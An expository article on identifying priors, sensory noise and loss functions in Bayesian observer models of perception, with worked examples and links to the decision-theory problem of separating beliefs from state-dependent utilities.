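# Recovering priors, sensory noise and loss functions from an observer's behaviour

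## The Bayesian observer and what it means to identify its parts

Bayesian models of perception treat people's reports about the world as sensible inferences from unreliable senses. Someone judging the distance to a parked car or the length of a pause has only a noisy impression of it. In these models, she combines that impression with what she already expects of cars or pauses, then gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, where loss measures how bad an error is. Researchers have applied these models to the perception of speed, orientation and duration, to movements such as throwing, and more recently to economic decisions.

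Models of this family have three hidden parts. The *prior* is the probability the observer assigns to each possible stimulus before any measurement. *Sensory noise* is random variation in the internal measurement of the same stimulus. The *loss function* is the penalty the observer attaches to each response given each true stimulus. Researchers cannot observe these parts directly, so they infer them from behaviour, which may not contain enough information to separate them. For example, a person who expects near objects and a person who is especially keen to avoid overestimating will both report distances that are too short. Inferring people's values from their choices poses a similar problem, because choices depend on how well people reason as well as on what they want.

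### From stimulus to response

Suppose a person glances at a target in a field and says how many metres away it is. The true distance is the *stimulus*, s. Her visual system turns it into an internal *measurement*, m, which varies from glance to glance even when the target doesn't move. A target at 15 metres may produce a measurement of 16 on one trial and 13.5 on the next. The standard deviation (SD) of these measurements is the noise level.

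She has access to m but never to s. To infer s from m, she needs to know how probable a measurement of 16 would be if the target stood at 12 metres, at 15, at 20, and so on. These values, taken across all possible distances, make up the *likelihood*, p(m | s). If we instead hold the stimulus fixed and let the measurement vary, p(m | s) is the distribution of measurements that this stimulus produces over many glances. Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, because the observer reasons with the likelihood, while the distribution of measurements is the source of the variation in her answers. In principle she could be wrong about her own noise, and then her likelihood would not match the measurements she gets. We assume for now that she is right about it.

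Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior, p(s), to give the *posterior*, her probabilities over distances once she has looked:

p(s | m) ∝ p(m | s) × p(s)

The posterior is a spread of probabilities, but the task calls for a single number, the *response* r. This is where the loss function L(r, s) comes in. For each response she might give, she averages the loss over the posterior, and she picks the response with the smallest average:

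r*(m) = the r that minimises ∫ L(r, s) p(s | m) ds

A Bayesian observer is a model of a person who follows this rule. The best response is the mean of the posterior if the loss is the squared error, and the median if it is the absolute error. If the loss penalises every miss equally, however small, the best response is the mode, the most probable distance.

Some numbers make the rule concrete. Let the prior be Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a mean of 10 metres and an SD of 4, and let the sensory noise be Gaussian with an SD of 2. The posterior is then Gaussian too, and its mean is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior mean. The weight on the measurement is

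w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance) = 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8

After a measurement of 16 metres, the posterior mean is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 10 = 14.8 metres, and the posterior variance is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. With squared error, the average loss of a response r is 3.2 + (r − 14.8)². Reporting 14.8 gives the lowest possible average loss, 3.2, while reporting the raw measurement of 16 gives 4.64.

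Over many trials the measurements of a target at 15 metres average 15, with an SD of 2. Each one becomes a response of 0.8m + 2, so the responses average 14 metres and have an SD of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The *bias*, the difference between the average response and the true value, is −1. A target at 5 metres draws an average response of 6, and a target at 10 draws 10. (The SD of 1.6 is not the observer's own uncertainty, which is the square root of 3.2, or about 1.8. Only the 1.6 shows up in behaviour.)

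The Bayesian observer accepts a bias because it lowers her average error. An observer who reported each measurement unchanged would have no bias and a mean squared error of 4. The Bayesian observer's mean squared error, averaged over the targets she expects to meet, is 3.2. Her error is lower than the unbiased observer's for any target between 4 and 16 metres and higher outside that range, but by her prior only about 13% of targets lie outside it.

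People do show this pattern. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar, 2012), participants clicked a mouse, waited for a yellow dot to flash, and then held the button down for as long as they had waited. The waits ranged from 450 to 825 milliseconds in one block and from 750 to 1,125 in another. Participants were close to accurate at the middle of each range, but held the button too long after short waits and let go too early after long ones. After a 750-millisecond wait, which occurred in both blocks, they let go too early in the block with shorter waits and too late in the other. The scatter of the responses also grew roughly in proportion to the wait, so the constant noise in the distance example is a simplification. Modellers often work on a logarithmic scale because the noise is closer to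 constant there.

### From responses back to the observer

*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the participant's inference problem from the researcher's. The participant has to infer the stimulus from a measurement. The researcher, who chose the stimulus and knows the response on each trial, uses these pairs to infer the participant's prior, noise and loss. Because the researcher never observes the measurement that connects stimulus and response, they have to average over all the values it might have taken.

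A researcher who knows that the prior and the noise are Gaussian and that the loss is squared error can recover the prior and the noise exactly from the responses. Suppose the average response plotted against the stimulus is a line with slope 0.8 and intercept 2, and the responses scatter around it with an SD of 1.6. The slope is w. Dividing the scatter by the slope gives the SD of the sensory noise, 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. Dividing the intercept by 1 − w gives the prior mean, 2 / 0.2 = 10. The prior variance is the noise variance times w / (1 − w), which is 4 × 4 = 16.

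That calculation assumes that only sensory noise makes the responses vary. Hand movements and speech add variation too, called *motor noise*. Consider a second observer, whose prior has a mean of 10 and an SD of 2, whose sensory noise has an SD of 1, and whose responses carry motor noise with an SD of about 1.39. The slope is again 0.8, the intercept is again 2, and the variance of the responses is 0.64 × 1 + 1.92 = 2.56, which is 1.6 squared. The SDs of this observer's prior and sensory noise are half those in the first example, yet the responses have the same distribution. Straub and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a model with logarithmic scales and motor noise. The data constrained the ratio of prior SD to sensory noise well, but the size of each only weakly. When they tested their method, they therefore fixed the sensory noise at its true value, which a researcher could measure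 in a separate experiment.

In an *estimation task*, the observer reports a value on a continuous scale, such as a distance, an angle or a duration. In *two-alternative forced choice*, the observer picks one of two options, for instance which of two patterns moved faster. Manning and colleagues explain that experimenters often prefer forced choice because motor noise can contaminate continuous reports.

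### Identifiable, degenerate, recoverable

A part of a model is *identifiable* if only one value of it can explain unlimited data from the stated experiment. Two different models are *degenerate* if they predict exactly the same behaviour. Both definitions depend on what counts as behaviour. For estimation tasks, Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, count the whole distribution of responses to each stimulus, so two models are degenerate only if they predict the same average response, scatter and distribution shape for every stimulus in the experiment.

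Even by this standard, it is not hard to build a degenerate pair in which a difference in prior offsets a difference in loss. Suppose the person throws a ball to the target instead of naming its distance, and there is no motor noise. Long throws are tiring, so Straub and colleagues study a loss that combines the squared error with a penalty on the size of the response. With a weight of 0.9 on error and 0.1 on effort, the best throw is 0.9 times the posterior mean. For the prior and noise of the first example, the throw is 0.9 × (0.8m + 2) = 0.72m + 1.8. A second thrower who does not mind the effort follows the same formula if she expects nearer targets.

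| | Thrower who minds the effort | Thrower who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 10 m | 6.43 m |
| Prior SD | 4 m | 3.21 m |
| Sensory noise SD | 2 m | 2 m |
| Loss | 0.9 × squared error + 0.1 × squared throw | squared error |
| Throws at a 15 m target | mean 12.6 m, SD 1.44 m | mean 12.6 m, SD 1.44 m |
| The same, with noise SD raised to 4 m | mean 11.25 m, SD 1.80 m | mean 9.78 m, SD 1.57 m |

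With the noise at 2 metres, the two throwers match at every distance, so no number of throws will distinguish them. A researcher who assumed squared error would conclude that the first thrower expects targets about six and a half metres away, when she expects them at ten. But if the researcher dims the light so that the noise doubles, their average throws at the same target differ by about a metre and a half. Whether a model is identifiable therefore depends on the experiment. Hahn and colleagues prove that two different noise levels are usually enough for a wide family of losses that depend only on the size of the error. Other degeneracies remain however the noise is changed. For example, multiplying the prior by some function of the stimulus and dividing the loss by the same function leaves the observer's behaviour unchanged.

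A part that is identifiable with unlimited data may not be recoverable in practice. The timing experiment was demanding, with participants doing 500 to 1,500 practice trials for each block and then about 1,000 test trials. In simulations by Hahn and colleagues, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of the prior when the loss function was known. When the loss function was unknown and all trials shared one noise level, even 40,000 trials were not always enough to identify which one had generated the responses.

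The difference matters because researchers read the fitted parts as facts about the mind. Acerbi and colleagues concluded from their participants' inferred priors that people learn a smoothed version of the distribution of durations they have met, and have trouble learning a distribution with two peaks. This conclusion holds only if the noise and the loss in the model are right, so they compared a range of candidates for both before reconstructing any prior. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, later observed that scientists trust such models to recover hidden mental representations faithfully, although several combinations of parts can yield indistinguishable results. Straub and colleagues report that, in a task where people had to produce a force of a given strength, one participant's inferred prior mean differed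 greatly depending on the loss function in the model.

Researchers usually fix one part in advance and infer the rest. Some measure how finely people can discriminate stimuli and derive the noise from that. Others take the prior from statistics of the natural environment, or impose a loss function through payment or feedback. Often they simply assume a loss function. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025), a study of how people perceive probabilities, takes the response to be the posterior mean, which amounts to assuming squared error, and infers the prior and the sensory encoding from behaviour. If people weigh their errors differently, the inferred prior may have the wrong shape, and the model may still fit just as well.

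## Why prior and loss enter a choice only as a product

Doubling the noise distinguished the two throwers, but no change in noise can distinguish two observers who differ only in their priors and loss functions if the product of prior and loss is the same for both.

### The rescaling proof

The observer's response minimises ∫ L(r, s) p(s | m) ds, where the posterior p(s | m) equals p(m | s) p(s) / p(m). The term p(m), the overall probability of the measurement, is the same whatever she answers, so it has no effect on which answer is best and we can drop it:

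r*(m) = the r that minimises ∫ p(m | s) × [p(s) L(r, s)] ds

The prior and the loss appear only inside the brackets, multiplied together. Now take any function g(s) that is positive for every stimulus. Give a second observer a prior that is g times the first prior, and a loss that is the first loss divided by g:

p′(s) = g(s) p(s) / Z  and  L′(r, s) = L(r, s) / g(s)

Z is the total of g(s) p(s) over all stimuli. It has to be finite, and dividing by it makes the new prior sum to one. When we multiply the new prior by the new loss, g cancels:

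p′(s) L′(r, s) = p(s) L(r, s) / Z

For any given measurement, the second observer's expected losses are the first observer's multiplied by a factor that is the same for every response, so the same response is best for both.

The proof uses no property of p(m | s), so it holds for noise of any size or shape. Both observers also receive the same distribution of measurements from each stimulus, so their responses have the same distribution for every stimulus in every experiment. Motor noise added after the choice does not change this. Their beliefs still differ, because after the same measurement the second observer's posterior is g times the first observer's, renormalised.

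The new loss is usually *state-dependent*, meaning that the same error incurs a larger loss for some true stimuli than for others. Without changing the observer's choices, we can also add to the loss any amount h(s) that depends only on the stimulus, because it raises or lowers the expected loss of every answer equally.

Acerbi and colleagues state the degeneracy for the prior, the likelihood and the loss together. If the three are multiplied by functions of the stimulus whose product is constant, the best response to a given measurement does not change. The likelihood is the easiest of the three to fix. If it has to come from a model of the noise, its values over all possible measurements must sum to one for each stimulus, so it cannot be multiplied by a function of the stimulus. No similar constraint prevents a change in the prior from being offset by a change in the loss.

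### Three listeners with one criterion

The simplest case is a yes-or-no task. On each trial a faint tone either plays or does not, and the participant says whether she heard it. She can make two errors, a *false alarm* (saying yes when there was no tone) and a *miss* (saying no when there was one). Suppose correct answers cost nothing. She should say yes when

P(tone | m) × cost of a miss > P(no tone | m) × cost of a false alarm

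Applying Bayes' rule to both sides and rearranging gives

p(m | tone) / p(m | no tone) > [P(no tone) / P(tone)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

On the left is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the measurement favours a tone. On the right is a single number, the *criterion*: the prior odds against a tone times the ratio of the stakes. (If correct answers carry rewards, each stake becomes the difference between answering wrongly and answering rightly.)

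Suppose the measurement m is Gaussian with an SD of 1 and a mean of 0 without a tone and d′ with one, so a larger d′ means the tone is easier to detect. When d′ = 1, the likelihood ratio is e^(m − 0.5), which exceeds 3 when m is above 0.5 + ln 3, or about 1.60. This happens on 5.5% of trials without a tone and about 27% of trials with one. Three different listeners have this criterion of 3.

| | Expects few tones | Dislikes false alarms | Some of each |
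|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a tone | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Prior odds against a tone | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Criterion | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hits and false alarms at d′ = 1 | 27%, 5.5% | 27%, 5.5% | 27%, 5.5% |
| Hits and false alarms at d′ = 2 | 67%, 6.1% | 67%, 6.1% | 67%, 6.1% |
| Her probability of a tone when the evidence just reaches the criterion | 50% | 75% | 67% |

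Setting g to 3 for a tone and 1 for no tone turns the first listener into the second. The prior weights change from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.75 and 0.75, which is an even chance, and the cost of a miss falls to a third of its value. Making the tone louder raises every listener's hit rate by the same amount. A psychologist who finds a listener reluctant to say yes has measured the criterion correctly but cannot tell whether the listener thinks tones are rare or hates making false alarms.

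### Distances under squared error

The same thing happens on a continuous scale. In the earlier distance example, an observer with a prior mean of 10 metres, a prior SD of 4 and a noise SD of 2 minimised her squared error by reporting 0.8m + 2. Let g(s) = e^(s/4), which grows by 28% with each metre. The second observer's prior is the first's multiplied by g. Multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential shifts its mean, here by the prior variance over 4, without changing its width, so the second prior has a mean of 10 + 16/4 = 14 metres and an SD of 4. Her loss is e^(−s/4) × (r − s)², which is squared error with a weight that falls by 22% per metre, so she weights an error about a target at 10 metres 2.7 times as heavily as the same error at 14.

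When squared error carries a weight that varies with the stimulus, the best response is the mean of the posterior reweighted in the same way. If the measurement is 16, the second observer's posterior has a mean of 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 14 = 15.6 and a variance of 3.2. Reweighting lowers the mean by 3.2/4 = 0.8, so she reports 14.8 metres, as the first observer does. If the noise SD doubles to 4, her posterior mean is 15 and its variance is 8, so reweighting lowers the mean by 2 and she reports 13. The first observer, weighting 16 and 10 equally, also reports 13. The extra noise increases the effect of the prior, and it increases the effect of the loss weighting by just enough to keep the two reports equal.

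A researcher who assumes plain squared error recovers the weight times the prior. For both observers that product is a Gaussian centred on 10 metres, but only one of them expects 10 metres, and the other expects 14. A driver reversing towards a wall, for example, has much more to lose from a half-metre error at one metre than at twenty, so her judgements would look like those of someone who expects walls to be close.

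The units in which error is measured can also change the recovered prior. Suppose an observer minimises her squared percentage error, (r − s)²/s², and her prior is lognormal (Gaussian on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 10 metres and a log-scale SD of 0.4. A researcher who assumes squared error in metres will recover her prior divided by s², which is lognormal with the same log-scale SD but a median of 10 × e^(−0.32), or 7.3 metres. Both losses fit her behaviour perfectly, and both are plausible.

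### The same problem in the theory of betting

The argument assumes that the observer minimises expected loss, that the researcher sees only her choices, and that the loss may be state-dependent. None of these premises is about perception, and decision theorists had met the same problem earlier, when they tried to measure people's beliefs through bets. In their terms, *utility* is loss with the sign reversed, and *states* of the world correspond to the stimulus.

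Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure how strongly a person believes something by the bets she would accept. He needed an event of probability one half to start from, and he assumed an "ethically neutral" one, which the person does not care about either way. He reasoned that if she is as happy to win a prize on such an event as on its opposite, she must think the two equally likely. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, objects that this assumes the prize is worth the same to her in both cases. Not caring how the event turns out does not guarantee that, because money can be more useful to her after one of two equally welcome outcomes.

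Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He laid down conditions on a person's preferences among bets and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single probability distribution over states. We can recover beliefs from choices alone only if that distribution is unique. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that it is unique only if the same prize has the same utility in every state, which Savage's conditions do not imply. Baccelli's proof uses the same rescaling as before. We can replace the person's distribution p with any other distribution q that gives every state some probability, even a uniform one, and multiply the utilities in each state by p/q without changing any preference.

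The best-known illustration comes from Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome to find out how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Savage admitted the difficulty in their correspondence, and the field mostly set it aside.

In some versions of the example, a theorist can at least tell from the husband's bets that they are not a reliable guide to his beliefs. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a husband who would become more cautious as a widower. Suppose he gives the operation an even chance of success, and the utility of £x to him is x if his wife lives and √x if she dies. He can bet that the operation will fail, or bet on an event that has a probability of only 0.1 and can occur only if she lives.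 With a prize of £100, the first bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the second. With a prize of £9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he chooses the first. This violates one of Savage's conditions, that the size of the prize should not affect which event a person would rather bet on.

If widowhood multiplies the value of money by a constant, Mr Smith's choices can satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still lead a theorist to the wrong belief. Suppose he gives his wife's operation one chance in three of success, and £100 would be worth half as much to him if she died. A £100 bet on success is then worth ⅓ × 100 to him and the same bet on failure ⅔ × 50. These are equal, so he is indifferent between the bets, and a theorist would infer that he gives his wife an even chance. In the extreme case, bets can hide a belief completely. Baccelli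 describes an expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election, but who dreads the result so much that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She will not bet on him at any price, so a theorist would infer that she considers his victory impossible.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the same problem can arise with nothing more than two currencies. Suppose the currencies trade one for one if some event happens, and the second is worth twice as much as the first if it does not. A person who is indifferent between betting on the event and against it when the prizes are in the first currency will, when they are in the second, value a bet against it twice as highly as a bet on it. A theorist who assumes that the first currency has constant value will infer that the person gives the event a probability of one half, and one who assumes this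 of the second will infer one third. The two observers who measured their errors in metres and in percentages differ in the same way. Herman Rubin had stated the general conclusion in the title of a 1987 paper, *A weak system of axioms for "rational" behavior and the nonseparability of utility from prior*. His axioms were weaker than Savage's and still led to Bayesian behaviour, but they gave no way to separate the utility from the prior.

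### Ways out, and what they cost

Most researchers exclude state-dependent losses, often by assuming an Lp loss, which is the size of the error raised to a power p. If the loss may depend only on the size of the error, dividing it by a function of the stimulus gives a loss outside the permitted family, so the prior and loss can no longer be rescaled against each other. This restriction is only partly testable. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) separates the claim that some state-independent utility fits a person's choices from the claim that this utility is the one she actually has. Choices can test the first claim, but the second needs other data. Similarly, in perception, a perfect fit by a squared-error model shows that the product of prior and loss can be written as a prior times squared error, but the observer's actual prior and loss may be different.

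How worrying this is depends on the task. Few participants have a personal stake in whether a pause lasted 700 or 750 milliseconds, so a laboratory observer is unlikely to resemble Mr Smith. The question of units is harder to dismiss, since observers may well care about proportional errors. A loss that grows with the stimulus is also harder to dismiss.

Paying participants for accuracy removes the degeneracy only if they adopt the loss that the rewards impose, which Acerbi and colleagues explicitly assume. Decision theorists use a *scoring rule* for this purpose, which pays a person according to the probability she announces and what then happens. Under a quadratic rule, someone who announces a probability q that an event will happen is penalised (1 − q)² if it does and q² if it does not. To minimise her average penalty, she should announce exactly what she believes.

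That works only if a pound of penalty matters equally to him in both cases. Mr Smith, who gives the operation one chance in three and would value money half as much if he were widowed, minimises ⅓ × (1 − q)² + ⅔ × ½ × q². The best q is one half, the same wrong answer that his bets gave. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which Kadane and Winkler first published in 1988, makes this point for lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. With each method, the elicited probabilities depend on both the payments and any other stake the expert has in the event. Smaller payments help with a person who dislikes risk, since she is nearly indifferent to risk over pennies, but they don't help here because a penny would still be worth half as much to Mr Smith as a widower.

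Another approach is to drop the premise that the researcher sees only choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added the preferences a person would have if the states had some hypothetical set of probabilities, and required her actual preferences to be consistent with them. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the resulting probability may not be unique, because it depends on which hypothetical probabilities the theorist picks. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) improves on this by having the person also rank lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and a sum of money.

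Mr Smith's case shows how such lotteries help. The theorist asks him to imagine that a fair coin will decide whether his wife survives, and to choose between £50 if she lives and £100 if she dies. If he is indifferent, money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. His bets have already shown that belief times value is equal for the two outcomes, so he must think her death twice as likely as her survival, which gives success a probability of one third. The drawback is that nobody can offer him this lottery. Baccelli argued in his 2015 paper that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in some such way, and that economists who admit only choices as evidence should take note.

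In perceptual experiments, a simpler equivalent is to ask for confidence. The three listeners with a criterion of 3 would report different probabilities of a tone (50%, 75% and 67%) when yes and no were equally attractive to them. But the researcher has to trust these reports. Paying listeners to be truthful requires a scoring rule, and a listener for whom money or errors matter more on some trials than on others will bias her reports for the same reason that she biases her answers.

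Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini held in 2004 that beliefs and state-dependent utilities can be separated only to the extent that the decision-maker can influence which state occurs. How much someone would give up to make a state more likely is evidence of her stake in it. Baccelli (2019) accepts that such influence can be sufficient but denies that it is necessary. It is of little use in perception, where the participant cannot influence the target's position. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the influence to the analyst instead. The person bets on related events, some of which arise because the analyst intervenes at random in the process that produces the original state. The paper acknowledges that this approach, like the usual one, needs an outside assumption that no choice data can test.

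Baccelli, who argues against the consensus, also contends that models are less exposed to the problem if they drop the premise that the observer minimises expected loss. For example, suppose a listener knows only that between 20% and 70% of trials contain a tone, assigns a loss of 1 to both errors, and chooses the response with the smaller worst-case expected loss. Before hearing anything, she faces an expected loss of up to 0.8 for saying yes and up to 0.7 for saying no, so she says no. Now rescale, with g equal to ⅓ for a tone and 1 for no tone. The range becomes 7.7% to 43.75%, and the loss for a miss becomes 3. The worst case is now 0.92 for saying yes and 1.31 for saying no, so she says yes. Her choice changes because each prior in the range needs its own constant Z, whereas the proof relied on a single constant for everything. Dropping the premise adds an unknown, however, because the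 researcher has to know which rule the observer follows. Baccelli describes the problem as more complex than his colleagues had thought, and no less embarrassing.

### Identification from better information

*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) seems to contradict the rescaling proof. It shows that beliefs and state-dependent utilities can both be recovered from choices under two conditions, one strictly more informative than the other. One condition is enough if the analyst knows exactly how informative the signals are. Lu gives the example of a manager who turns down minority applicants, either because he believes they are unqualified or because he does not want to work with them. In *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data*, Lu's example is a doctor who may recommend a drug because it is the best treatment or because its manufacturer pays him. Both examples concern prior and loss, and in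 both someone makes the same kind of decision many times. But the rescaling proof holds at every noise level, so how can a change in information help?

The listener with even odds, whose loss from a false alarm is three times her loss from a miss, shows how. If tones play on half of the trials and she is offered bets before she hears anything, she bets as if a tone had a probability of 25%, because her bets reflect her greater loss from false alarms as well as her beliefs. If she can then hear perfectly, she bets as if certain of a tone on half of the trials and of silence on the rest. Her apparent probability of a tone therefore averages 25% without information and 50% with it. A Bayesian's probabilities cannot rise predictably like this, because if she expected the evidence to raise her probability on average, she should have raised it already. The mismatch shows that her stakes are unequal,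 and only a ratio of three to one reconciles the two figures. When the analyst knows the signal, one condition is enough. At d′ = 1, a listener who expects a tone on a quarter of trials, and gets one on a quarter of them, says yes on 11% of trials, while the listener with even odds, who gets a tone on half of them, says yes on 16.5%.

Lu's identification keeps all three premises, that the observer maximises expected utility, that the analyst sees only her choices, and that her utilities can vary from state to state. But it also requires her prior to match how often each stimulus occurs, whereas the rescaling argument relies on the unstated premise that the two can differ. The rescaling leaves the responses to each stimulus unchanged, so it also leaves their overall frequencies unchanged if the mix of stimuli stays the same. Those frequencies can reveal the prior only if the stimuli occur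 as often as the observer expects, so that her posteriors average out to her prior.

Unless we assume that the observer's prior matches the true frequencies, we again can't separate the prior from the loss. Suppose a listener minds misses and false alarms equally but wrongly expects tones on a quarter of the trials, when they play on half. With no information she bets as if a tone had a probability of 25%, with perfect hearing she is certain of a tone half the time, and at d′ = 1 she says yes on 16.5% of trials. Her record is identical to that of the listener who had the odds right and disliked false alarms. In hiring or medicine, where the analyst often cannot observe the true state, it may be reasonable to assume that experienced people have the frequencies about right. In a perceptual experiment the researcher sets the frequencies, and often wants to find out whether participants have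 learned them.

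## What response errors reveal about sensory noise

The answers of the three listeners who shared a criterion of 3 don't reveal their beliefs or their stakes, but they do reveal how well the listeners hear. With 27% hits and 5.5% false alarms, the criterion is 0.6 SDs above the average measurement on trials with a tone and 1.6 SDs above the average on trials without one. The two averages are therefore 1 SD apart, so d′ is 1. This calculation doesn't use the listener's prior or losses. Sensory noise is the easiest part of a Bayesian observer to recover, because the prior and the loss act on a measurement only after the noise has entered it.

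### How often two responses come out in the wrong order

For estimation tasks, Hahn and colleagues describe the measurement as m = F(s) + noise. The *encoding function* F converts the stimulus s to an internal scale, and the noise is Gaussian with an SD of σ. Where F is steep, a small change in the stimulus changes the measurement a lot, so neighbouring stimuli are easy to tell apart. *Fisher information*, J, measures this precision, and its square root is the slope of F divided by σ. In the distance example, F has a slope of 1 everywhere and σ is 2 metres, so √J is 0.5 per metre.

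To find √J from responses, a researcher can show the observer a target at 15 metres and another at 15.5, many times each, and count how often the farther one draws the larger response. Her prior and loss function determine which response follows each measurement. But if a larger measurement always leads to a larger response, they cannot affect which of two responses is larger. The farther target draws the larger response exactly when it produces the larger measurement. The difference between two measurements is Gaussian with an SD of σ√2, so

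P(response to s + h > response to s) = Φ([F(s + h) − F(s)] / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The probability is one half when h is zero. It then begins to rise at a rate of √J / (2√π), because the standard Gaussian curve has a height of 1/√(2π) at its centre. Rearranging gives the formula of Hahn and colleagues:

√J(s) = 2√π × d/dh P(response to s + h > response to s), evaluated at h = 0

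With a noise SD of 2 metres, the target at 15.5 metres gets the larger response in 57% of pairs. The excess over 50% is 0.07 for half a metre, or 0.14 per metre. Multiplying 0.14 by 2√π, which is about 3.54, gives about 0.5, and the inverse of 0.5 is the noise SD of 2 metres. The two throwers from the earlier example, one who minded the effort and one who expected nearer targets, would also give 57%, and so would the observer who reports 0.8m + 2.

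Hahn and colleagues prove that, without motor noise, the error in this formula shrinks exponentially as the sensory noise gets smaller. The formula requires responses that rise with the measurement. An observer who rounds every distance to the nearest five metres gives the same answer after many different measurements, so we can't tell from two equal answers which measurement was larger.

The recovered precision agrees with independent evidence. In an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues, people saw a tilted pattern for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds and then reproduced its angle. Hahn and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to 1,000 trials from each duration separately. At every duration, precision was higher near horizontal and vertical than at oblique angles, and the five precision curves were similar when scaled to the same total. Their average resembled the precision that earlier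 researchers had derived from discrimination thresholds. It also resembled the frequency of different angles in photographs, as expected if the visual system devotes most precision to common stimuli. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* reports that, when a pattern's surroundings had no orientation, Fisher information from behaviour and from neural responses varied with angle in a similar way.

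Hahn and colleagues found in simulations that large sensory noise obscured the details of the prior, but precision could still be estimated. They also suggest that estimation tasks may need fewer trials than forced-choice tasks to map how precision varies across stimuli.

### Separating sensory noise from motor noise

Motor noise can reverse the order of two responses, so the formula counts it as sensory noise. The earlier Gaussian calculation also counted motor noise as sensory noise, so it could not distinguish two observers whose prior SDs and noise SDs differed by a factor of two.

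Suppose an observer has a prior SD of 4 metres, a sensory noise SD of 2 metres and a motor noise SD of 1 metre. Her slope is 0.8 and her response variance is 0.64 × 4 + 1 = 3.56, so her response SD is 1.89 metres. Dividing this by the slope gives an apparent noise SD of 2.36 metres, so a researcher who ignores her motor noise will overestimate her sensory noise.

A second noise level solves the problem. If the researcher dims the light until the noise SD is 4, her slope falls to 0.5 and her response variance rises to 0.25 × 16 + 1 = 5. The researcher doesn't need to know how much noise the dim light adds. For any slope w, the noise variance is the prior variance times (1 − w)/w, and the response variance that comes from it is w² times as large, or w(1 − w) times the prior variance. The two conditions therefore give two equations:

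0.16 × prior variance + motor variance = 3.56
0.25 × prior variance + motor variance = 5

Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.09 × prior variance = 1.44, so the prior variance is 16 and the prior SD is 4. The motor variance is 1, and the two slopes give noise SDs of 2 and 4. An observer with a prior SD of 2, a noise SD of 1 and a motor variance of 2.92 matches the first condition exactly, but when her noise doubles, her response variance is 3.92 instead of 5.

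Not every pair of noise levels works. If the researcher had raised the noise SD to 8 metres, the slope would have been 0.2. The response variance would have been 3.56 again, because 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2, so the two equations would have been identical. In the very dim condition, the observer relies so heavily on her prior that little of the extra noise reaches her responses. A third noise level would remove the ambiguity.

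Hahn and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't assume a Gaussian prior. Their result that two noise levels usually suffice still holds if the observer's responses contain symmetric motor noise and she guesses on a constant share of trials. But Straub and colleagues note that motor noise depends on the force a person produces. They model it as constant on a logarithmic scale, which makes larger responses more variable.

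In their model the person also allows for motor noise when choosing an action, so this noise can cause bias as well as scatter. Suppose a thrower minimises her squared error, and her throws vary around the intended distance with a log-scale SD of 0.2. Long misses are larger than short ones, and the scatter grows with the distance she aims for, so her best policy is to aim about 6% short of her posterior mean. A researcher who left out her motor noise might attribute the shortfall to her prior or to a dislike of effort.

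### Observers who misjudge their own noise

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how noisy her measurements are. If she is wrong, two different noise levels affect her responses. The noise she believes she has determines how much she trusts a measurement, while her actual noise determines how much the measurements vary:

w = prior variance / (prior variance + believed noise variance)
response SD = w × actual noise SD

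Without motor noise, dividing the response SD by the slope still gives her actual noise SD, so the mistake affects the estimate of her prior but not of √J. The slope depends only on the ratio of her believed noise SD to her prior SD. An observer with a believed noise SD of 2 and a prior SD of 4 has a slope of 0.8, and so does one with a believed noise SD of 1 and a prior SD of 2. If the actual noise SD is 2 for both and their prior means are the same, their responses have the same distribution. A researcher who assumes that people know their own noise will infer a prior SD of 4 for both, which is twice the second observer's true value.

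Testing the observers at another noise level does not necessarily distinguish them. If the actual noise SD doubles to 4 and the second observer believes it is 2, both slopes fall to 0.5 and the responses match again. Her mistake would show only if the ratio of believed to actual noise changed. For example, if she failed to notice that the light had dimmed, her slope would stay at 0.8 instead of falling.

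The observers differ in confidence. After any measurement, the first has a posterior SD of about 1.8 metres, and the second, who overrates her eyesight, has one of about 0.9 metres. A researcher could measure this difference by asking each for a range that she is 95% sure contains the target, if they answer honestly.

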